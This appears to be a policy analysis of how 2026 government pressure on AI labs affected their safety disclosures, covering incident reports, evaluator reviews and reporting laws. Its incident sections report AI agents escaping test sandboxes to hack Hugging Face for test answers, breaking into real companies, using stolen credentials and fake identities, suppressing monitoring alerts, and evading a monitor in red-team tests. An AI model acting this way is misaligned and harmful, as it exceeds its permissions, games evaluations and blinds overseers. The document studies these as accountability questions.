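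Anthropic received thanks, but one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set the company back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA is considering further rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any significant finding first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

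The labs' public reactions differed in tone. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a podcast released a day later, Altman said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees what. Both positions are reasonable. A finding that could expose the world's bank transfers is a matter for governments, but "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," as the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters.

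Officials do not seem to have meant the pause as a punishment. They would have had the same reason to ask for it if a spy or a rival had told them about the research. But it still puts a lab that reports at a disadvantage, because a lab that kept quiet could have carried on working. The two labs' separate discoveries suggest that a quiet lab could not have kept the secret for long. If the NSA does not ask for the same pause from labs that told it nothing, candid labs will fall behind silent ones, and the next lab to make such a discovery may take that into account when deciding whether to report. A first-look rule that applied to every lab would reduce this disadvantage, though it has other problems.

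The labs wrote that they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside can check. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes a similar problem among experts. As Soghoian understands it, people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Private reporting to the government can therefore mean less disclosure to everyone else.

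### Why did Anthropic fare worse in June?

| Episode | Who told officials | First official response | Authority | What the lab lost | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in public | NSA was using it within weeks | None needed | Nothing visible at first | A government user |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon | Ban three days after release | Export control letter | 18 days of general sales, some customers' trust | Closer ties with officials |
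| GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Request before release | Request only | A delay of unknown length | An orderly release, then federal sales |
| Cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google | Request to pause, by October for Anthropic | Request only | Research time | Public thanks |

The government's different treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 looks like favouritism, and bad relations with Anthropic may well have contributed, since officials said openly that they had lost trust in the company. The best evidence of unequal treatment is Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do everything in the Amazon demonstration. An independent comparison of Fable and GPT-5.5 would show whether officials had tolerated the same danger from OpenAI.

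Other facts fit the theory less well. Reuters reported that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration had been easing in parts of the government when the order came. The controls ended in under three weeks, which is quick if the aim was retaliation. In the cryptography case, two labs with very different histories in Washington brought similar findings to the same agency, and officials asked both to pause and then thanked both. This is the closest comparison in the record, and it shows no obvious penalty for the lab in disfavour. By then, however, Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely, and officials needed both labs to keep a secret.

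Timing explains much of the difference in how the government treated the two companies, without any favouritism. When the Fable order was issued, the executive order was ten days old and had no finished framework. Customers were already using Fable, so any restriction meant taking it away from them. Officials could approach OpenAI before GPT-5.6 went on sale, and they had learned from Fable what happened if they waited. But they had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch and could have asked Anthropic for a delay then. Records of what officials asked of Anthropic in the weeks before launch would show whether it had the same opportunity as OpenAI to resolve their concerns early.

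The administration says it treated the two labs differently because Anthropic would not promise to withdraw its model, whereas OpenAI negotiated. But officials asked much more of Anthropic. OpenAI was asked to hold back a model it had not yet released, while Anthropic was asked to withdraw one from millions of people, perhaps within 90 minutes and without seeing the evidence. The call logs, the Commerce letter and Amazon's report would show how long Anthropic had and what it knew, but not what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. No lab on good terms with the White House is known to have refused such a request.

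The NSA may also have found dangers in Mythos 5 that it did not find in GPT-5.6. The obvious way to check is to compare their scores on the NSA's classified benchmark, but even the labs may not see their own scores. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. A lab that wrongly suspects bias may therefore be unable to find out that it is wrong.

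Timing and conduct seem to explain most of the difference, with poor relations making officials less patient. This judgement rests on a single pair of cases, and a better comparison might change it. In July, for example, OpenAI's models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That was an actual intrusion, whereas the public evidence against Fable concerned what a user might do. A full account of what officials then asked of OpenAI would help show whether they are equally strict with both labs.

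The visible cases may also be unrepresentative. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". The public tends to hear about a case when a product vanishes or someone leaks a request, so quiet compromises are probably missing from the record. Officials have been more even-handed than the Fable affair suggests if several of the hidden cases involve OpenAI or Google, and less so if nearly all of them involve Anthropic. The administration could help settle the question by publishing a list of those models, with their developers and the reasons for each decision, without revealing how any of the models work.

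## What labs have disclosed and withheld

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several long reports on break-ins by their own models, including break-ins the victims had not noticed. These reports are some evidence that the punishment of Anthropic did not frighten labs into silence. But more capable models also give labs more to report, and counting disclosures does not show how much the labs left out.

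### The record before the disputes

Labs differed widely in openness before officials punished any of them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though new questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest at 95 and xAI scored 14, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in between.

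The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

Neither index separately measures how open labs are about dangerous capabilities. IBM does not build frontier models, so it has few such capabilities to disclose. The safety index grades what a lab does as well as what it publishes, so a lab that honestly described poor safeguards would still get a poor grade. Both indexes are more useful as a baseline because they predate the disputes of 2026.

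The documents labs publish at launch are more relevant. The table covers one major 2025 launch by each of the five labs and one 2026 launch by each of the two labs most involved in that year's disputes.

| Lab | Model and release | Safety report | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | Same day | Could not rule out serious help with biological and other weapons |
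| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | With the release | Included tests of finding new software flaws |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Same day | Treated as "High" for biological and chemical dangers |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Same day | "Critical" for hacking |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Few details at first, more in a later report |
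| xAI | Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Tests of biological knowledge and hacking |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 5, 2025 | Same day | Brief conclusions on weapons and hacking, few numbers |

xAI was already publishing much less than Anthropic in 2025, when both were favoured suppliers. The gap was still there in early 2026, when xAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and Anthropic was in disfavour, but because it predates that split, it doesn't by itself show that favour makes labs secretive.

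### How the Hugging Face intrusion came out

The most serious incident of the summer became public because the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it first. On July 16, 2026, the company said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but that it did not know which model was responsible. The agent got in through a malicious dataset and took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced safeguards for a test. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

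OpenAI's disclosure gave the public new information, because Hugging Face had not identified the model. But Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and was still investigating, so OpenAI must have thought the chance of discovery, p, was fairly high. A lab that cared only about its own interests would probably have come forward too.

OpenAI also disclosed more over time. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in the report that the agents had also entered other companies' environments, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs. It also said that a monitoring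 tool had alerted the company on June 27 to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, and that the staff on call had decided the test did not need to stop.

That alert came two days after news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore had an obvious motive to keep quiet about the alert, though its staff may have misjudged what they saw. Records of when OpenAI's executives learned of the alert, and whether they mentioned it to officials during the talks, would help show whether this was a mistake or concealment. Records of when they learned of the other victims would also help, because a full account can take five weeks whether a company is investigating honestly or releasing bad news in instalments.

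### Failures that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's disclosures that summer are better evidence of candour, because the affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, notified on July 27 the affected organisations it could reach, and published on July 30.

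In each case, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

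The reporting condition does not easily explain why Anthropic published. If the victims had noticed nothing since the earliest of these incidents in April, p may have been quite low. But it was not negligible, because Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had its own records, and OpenAI's announcement had given every other lab and tester a reason to search theirs. Anthropic could also compare itself with a rival whose case was worse. In its post, Anthropic listed the differences and called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

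Six weeks later, on September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It reported that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The first report came out quickly but presented the company too favourably. A rule that rewarded speed without requiring corrections would encourage reports like that.

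The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found it while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Giving outsiders access therefore raised the chance of discovery even before they had read anything. After finding the incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

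On October 9, Anthropic published a report on less serious misbehaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data or on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

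Some of the withheld names became public anyway. Anthropic later confirmed to Axios that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect total vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. Claude did not access any individual voter's records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In July, another Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

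That criticism is a real drawback of disclosure, since the police might otherwise never have connected the tip with Anthropic. But the police objected to the delay. In the earlier arithmetic, a larger penalty for late reports gives a lab a reason to report at once. Such complaints could therefore encourage candour, but only if the lab knew of the problem for most of the delay. If the lab took two months to find the tip, a harsh response mainly punishes it for looking.

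A government tester made one further case public, so Anthropic could not have kept the finding to itself, whatever it feared from Washington. On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In one of them the model used fake identities to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23.

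| Finding | Who published first | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, July 16 | Days after the intrusion, 19 days after OpenAI's first alert |
| Three break-ins by Claude | Anthropic, July 30 | Six days after discovery; the earliest dated from April |
| Mythos 5 in British tests | AI Security Institute, August 4 | Not clear |
| Astra's possible "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI, August 7 | One day after OpenAI reached its conclusion |
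| Fourth break-in by Claude | Anthropic, September 9 | About eight months after the event; found in August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic, October 9, unnamed | More than two months after the event |

### OpenAI's "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's announcement about Astra was the fastest in the table. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating at the launch on September 3. According to the overview, a suitably equipped Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing every stage.

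OpenAI published the full system card on the same day. The card includes a log of later changes, which lists updated alignment tests on September 22 and a new appendix on September 29 (OpenAI, 2026). Such a log lets readers check whether a lab has quietly removed a result.

Astra went on sale as planned, and officials did not ban it as they had banned Fable 5. OpenAI's executives signed the White House accord that same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November with the same "Critical" rating. These events are evidence against a severe public penalty, but they provide little evidence about milder ones, because a private demand or an unannounced delay would not be publicly visible.

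It is also unclear how much OpenAI risked by publishing, since a warning about hacking ability can attract government and security customers, as it did for Mythos Preview. Before the launch, OpenAI had said it planned to give more defenders, beyond the first testers, access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

### What outsiders saw and the public did not

Anthropic's most detailed safety document is its risk report, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the danger from all its models together. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a safety filter had gone unnoticed for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Outsiders probably would not have found either problem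 soon.

METR read a fuller version of Anthropic's Risk Report than the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

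The omissions therefore made Anthropic look safer than it was, whatever its reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing. So readers know that the missing examples exist and that including them would have made Anthropic look less safe, which is far more than they usually know about withheld information.

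The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters because a lab whose AI builds better AI might gain dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test for them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower but considered a figure above two plausible. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the public version would be more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

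METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities,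 before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Like a lab deciding what to disclose, an evaluator must choose between publishing everything it thinks, at the risk of losing access, and softening its findings to keep that access. METR did publish its criticism, but a less established evaluator with one large client might not.

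OpenAI has let outsiders publish unwelcome findings too. In October METR reported that it and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two studies addressed different questions, so the change between March and November doesn't necessarily mean that labs became more secretive. The pilot was about AI agents escaping control inside the labs, whereas the November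 study needed figures on how fast Anthropic was improving its methods, which any company would want to hide from competitors.

### How to test for an effect

To test whether official punishment changed labs' candour, a researcher would start with two dates. On February 27 officials announced the sanctions that followed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and on June 12 they imposed export controls on its newest models. The researcher would list every major release and known incident for about a year on either side, and score each lab's documents against one fixed checklist. It would cover whether the lab reported results for biological weapons, whether it described failed safeguards, and how many days passed between discovery and publication. As far as possible, the scorers should not know which lab wrote each document.

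Next comes a comparison between labs, because some changes affect all of them. Suppose Anthropic's documents covered 80% of the checklist before February 27 and 70% afterwards, while OpenAI's went from 70% to 68%. The estimated effect of the punishment is

(70 − 80) − (68 − 70) = −8

percentage points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the sanctions both labs would have changed by the same amount, which a researcher can check by running the same calculation on an earlier date when nothing happened.

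Comparing a punished lab with an unpunished one misses any chilling effect they share. If the punishment of Anthropic also frightened OpenAI, and both labs' disclosure scores fell by 10 points, the estimated effect would be zero even though both had become more secretive. Labs outside America might be a better comparison because they have less to fear from Washington, but they face different laws and customers.

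The small number of labs is another obstacle. If one of five labs is punished, it would show the largest fall in disclosure one time in five by chance alone. Only more episodes can fix this, such as a lab regaining favour or a second lab losing it, however good the scoring is.

Counting disclosures is also misleading, because nobody outside a lab knows how many findings it had to choose from. A lab that publishes 8 of its 10 serious findings one year and 15 of 30 the next has nearly doubled its disclosures, but the share it publishes has fallen from 80% to 50%. Evaluators who see both the private and public versions of a lab's reports could measure that share. METR already says whether redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it could also report how many important findings the lab held back, without revealing what they were.

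A few documents fall close to the first date. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and published both reviews with a list of the differences between them. METR received the second version on the day the Pentagon signed the formal designation. Any reduction in disclosure between the two versions would be worth examining, but Anthropic had only four days to revise the report after the sanctions began, and it was probably also responding to METR's comments.

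Anthropic gave outsiders more access after June, although Amazon's findings had led to the ban on Fable 5 and a frightened lab might have restricted outside testing. It gave METR access from August, and its September agreement for an investigation of the four break-ins allowed employees to share confidential information. By October it had announced broader access for independent evaluators. However, Anthropic had promised officials more openness to get its models back, so these steps may reflect pressure more than a lack of fear.

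### Rival explanations

Competition can explain much of what labs withheld. Anthropic cited it as the reason for the November redactions, and the material METR lists as missing is consistent with that explanation, since estimates of algorithmic progress would help a rival. But competition can also lead a lab to publish. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and each lab gains if customers see it as the more honest of the two.

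The risk of lawsuits also gives labs reasons both to withhold and to disclose. A company whose database Claude copied might sue, which gives a lab a reason to admit as little as possible. But concealment that later comes out in court looks worse than early notice, and both labs were preparing to go public, so they had to consider what investors could later accuse them of hiding.

Security explains some omissions better than fear of officials does. Anthropic had good reason not to name the agency whose website had a basic flaw. Outsiders can't easily check such explanations, because the lab is withholding the details that would confirm them. An evaluator with access to those details could say which redactions protect a third party and which mainly protect the lab.

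New legal duties in Europe and some American states took effect or came closer over the same period, so some disclosures that look voluntary may have been preparation for them. A lab's views also affect what it discloses. Anthropic argues that the industry should slow down, and its September report cited the break-ins as support. A lab that campaigns for caution loses less by publishing alarming results, and might have published them under any administration.

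The record of 2026 rules out the simplest version of the chilling effect, in which severe punishment stops labs from disclosing failures. Anthropic published serious failures despite being punished, and OpenAI published some too after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Both might have published more, or sooner, in a calmer year, but nothing yet public can settle that. The evidence is thinner for Google, Meta and xAI, because nobody has scored their 2026 documents against their earlier ones. If any lab has decided since February to drop a biological test or keep a result private, these publications are very unlikely to show it.

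## Legal duties to report and the discretion to enforce them

OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their 2026 findings by choice, and a more nervous lab could have stayed silent. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring some disclosure. Silence can now be an offence, so its expected cost, p × f, includes legal penalties as well as lost contracts and customers. But officials still decide which failures to disclose to investigate and how severely to punish them.

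### What the three laws require

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and release reports. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the New York and California laws.

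The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
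| Test results | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Kept on file for the Commission; a full report around release under the Code |
| Deadline after an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
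| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who may enforce | The attorney general alone | The new office and the attorney general | The Commission alone |

California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could in some cases be stricter than New York's 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York's deadline as running from the lab's determination that an incident has happened, and California's as running from discovery. A lab that takes three weeks after discovery to determine that an incident has happened could meet New York's deadline and miss California's.

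### Dangers found in testing

Suppose a lab learns in March that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and releases the model in June. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release, which it can do in the system card. The lab does not have to tell the public anything before then. If it also uses the model internally and assesses the risk of doing so, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of that assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

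In Europe, the lab must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. If it has signed the Code, it gives the AI Office a detailed report around the time of release. A lab that has not signed must still keep its test results and give them to the Commission on request.

The California and EU rules therefore cover dangerous capabilities found in testing, but neither requires a lab to report one within days of finding it, because the fast deadlines apply only to incidents. A lab that shelves the model may never have to tell the public what the model could do, and SB 53 does not require it to warn a rival whose next model will probably have the same capability.

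The EU goes further than California in requiring labs to look for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. A developer that commits to more tests therefore has more commitments it could break.

### The incident that California's law missed

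SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that kills or injures someone. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

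OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the hack killed no one and did less than $1 billion of damage. At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. So labs disclosed the best-known failures of the summer even though California's incident rules did not require it.

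Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A high threshold can be justified, because an emergency office that receives every odd test result may miss an important one. But the threshold also excludes near misses, the kind of event that pilots report to NASA. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

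In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which had not covered OpenAI's own hack. The request may be sincere, but a stronger law would also suit OpenAI, because a company that has already publicly disclosed its worst incident loses little from a rule that makes its rivals disclose theirs.

The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require a victim, and it leaves the most room for judgement. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether the law required OpenAI to report this depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the risk rose "materially". The lab decides both questions first, in private, and officials can question its judgement only if they learn of the incident.

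The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. The Act therefore may or may not cover a break-in by an unreleased model.

### What stays confidential

Under SB 53, incident reports, summaries about internal use and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly figures on incidents without naming the labs. A lab may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction where it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so a later attorney general or Congress will know where to look for the redacted material.

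Confidential does not mean that the report stays in Sacramento. The attorney general or the emergency office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the lab's cybersecurity and national security before they do. The risk that a federal official will use the report against a lab he dislikes is not on that list. A lab on bad terms with Washington therefore cannot treat California as a safe place to confess. (Summaries about internal use are safer, because the provision on sharing does not mention them.)

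Like the aviation reporting system, California's SB 53 separates the office that receives reports from the official who can seek a fine. But labs lack the protection that pilots have, because nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from reading a lab's report and suing over what it describes.

Employees get more protection than companies do. A lab may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections raise the chance of detection at every lab, including those with political allies in office. New York dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits from the final RAISE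 Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### A complaint in February 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. The framework called for extra safeguards against a model at that level acting on its own, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

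The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often say this, with good reason, since a public investigation can hurt an innocent company. But it leaves other labs unable to tell whether the office accepted OpenAI's reading, thought the matter too small, or is still working on it. The Midas Project cannot force an answer, because only the attorney general may sue for penalties.

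Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low bar, since it mostly requires a lab to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. If so, a lab can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. OpenAI was exposed to the complaint because its framework promised something specific. A cynical lab will respond by writing a vaguer framework, and readers will learn less from it.

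Enforcers also have discretion over the size of the penalty. SB 53 ties it to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. If a hidden incident has a 30% chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $300,000, which is trivial compared with the "multiple billions" that Anthropic feared from the Pentagon's sanctions. Under the EU's rules, a lab with $20 billion in turnover faces a fine of up to $600 million, or an expected fine of up to $180 million at the same odds. Of the three laws, only the EU's allows a fine large enough to outweigh a serious political penalty for a frontier lab.

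### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, so a lab can face a lawsuit over an incident even if it was right that the incident was not reportable.

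The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and assured the public that it was watching closely. OpenAI disputes this and describes its response to the attack as "extensive and transparent".

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which agents escaped its control during tests, although it told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, the public heard about a third of them at most. Outsiders trying to judge a lab's candour normally lack the total, but here an official with a subpoena obtained it. The count should be read cautiously, because many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial and the parties may disagree about what counts as losing control. It would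 be far more useful alongside the same figure for another lab.

Bonta's suit treats the undisclosed incidents as part of the deception, but it also uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. Boone reports that it cites OpenAI's October finding about disabled monitoring and a paper the company published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another lab could see the suit as a reason to disclose more, since the charge of concealment would be much weaker if OpenAI had published all 80 incidents. The lawyer could also see it as a reason to disclose less, since Bonta would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing after July, though his subpoena might have produced the same facts.

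OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has found. Anthropic and Meta did have breakouts too. But the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, by the state's account, and the victim had to detect and stop it. Anthropic had fewer known break-ins and told the victims it could reach. These differences are enough to explain why a prosecutor would start with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance. A good check on its even-handedness will be whether it asks Anthropic and Meta for the same count of incidents, and what it does with the answers.

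The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counts each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $5 billion if it counts each of a million misled users. California courts have sometimes counted by victim in consumer cases, so the attorney general has wide discretion over how large a penalty to seek. He also wants a court to order OpenAI to change the alleged practices and give up the profits from them, which could cost it more than the fines.

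### Leniency that anyone can have

The Commission offers companies better treatment if they sign the Code of Practice. In 2025 it said it would judge signatories mainly by whether they followed the Code, and in the first year would treat those that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

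Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. If Meta and OpenAI hid identical incidents, Meta might well receive the larger fine.

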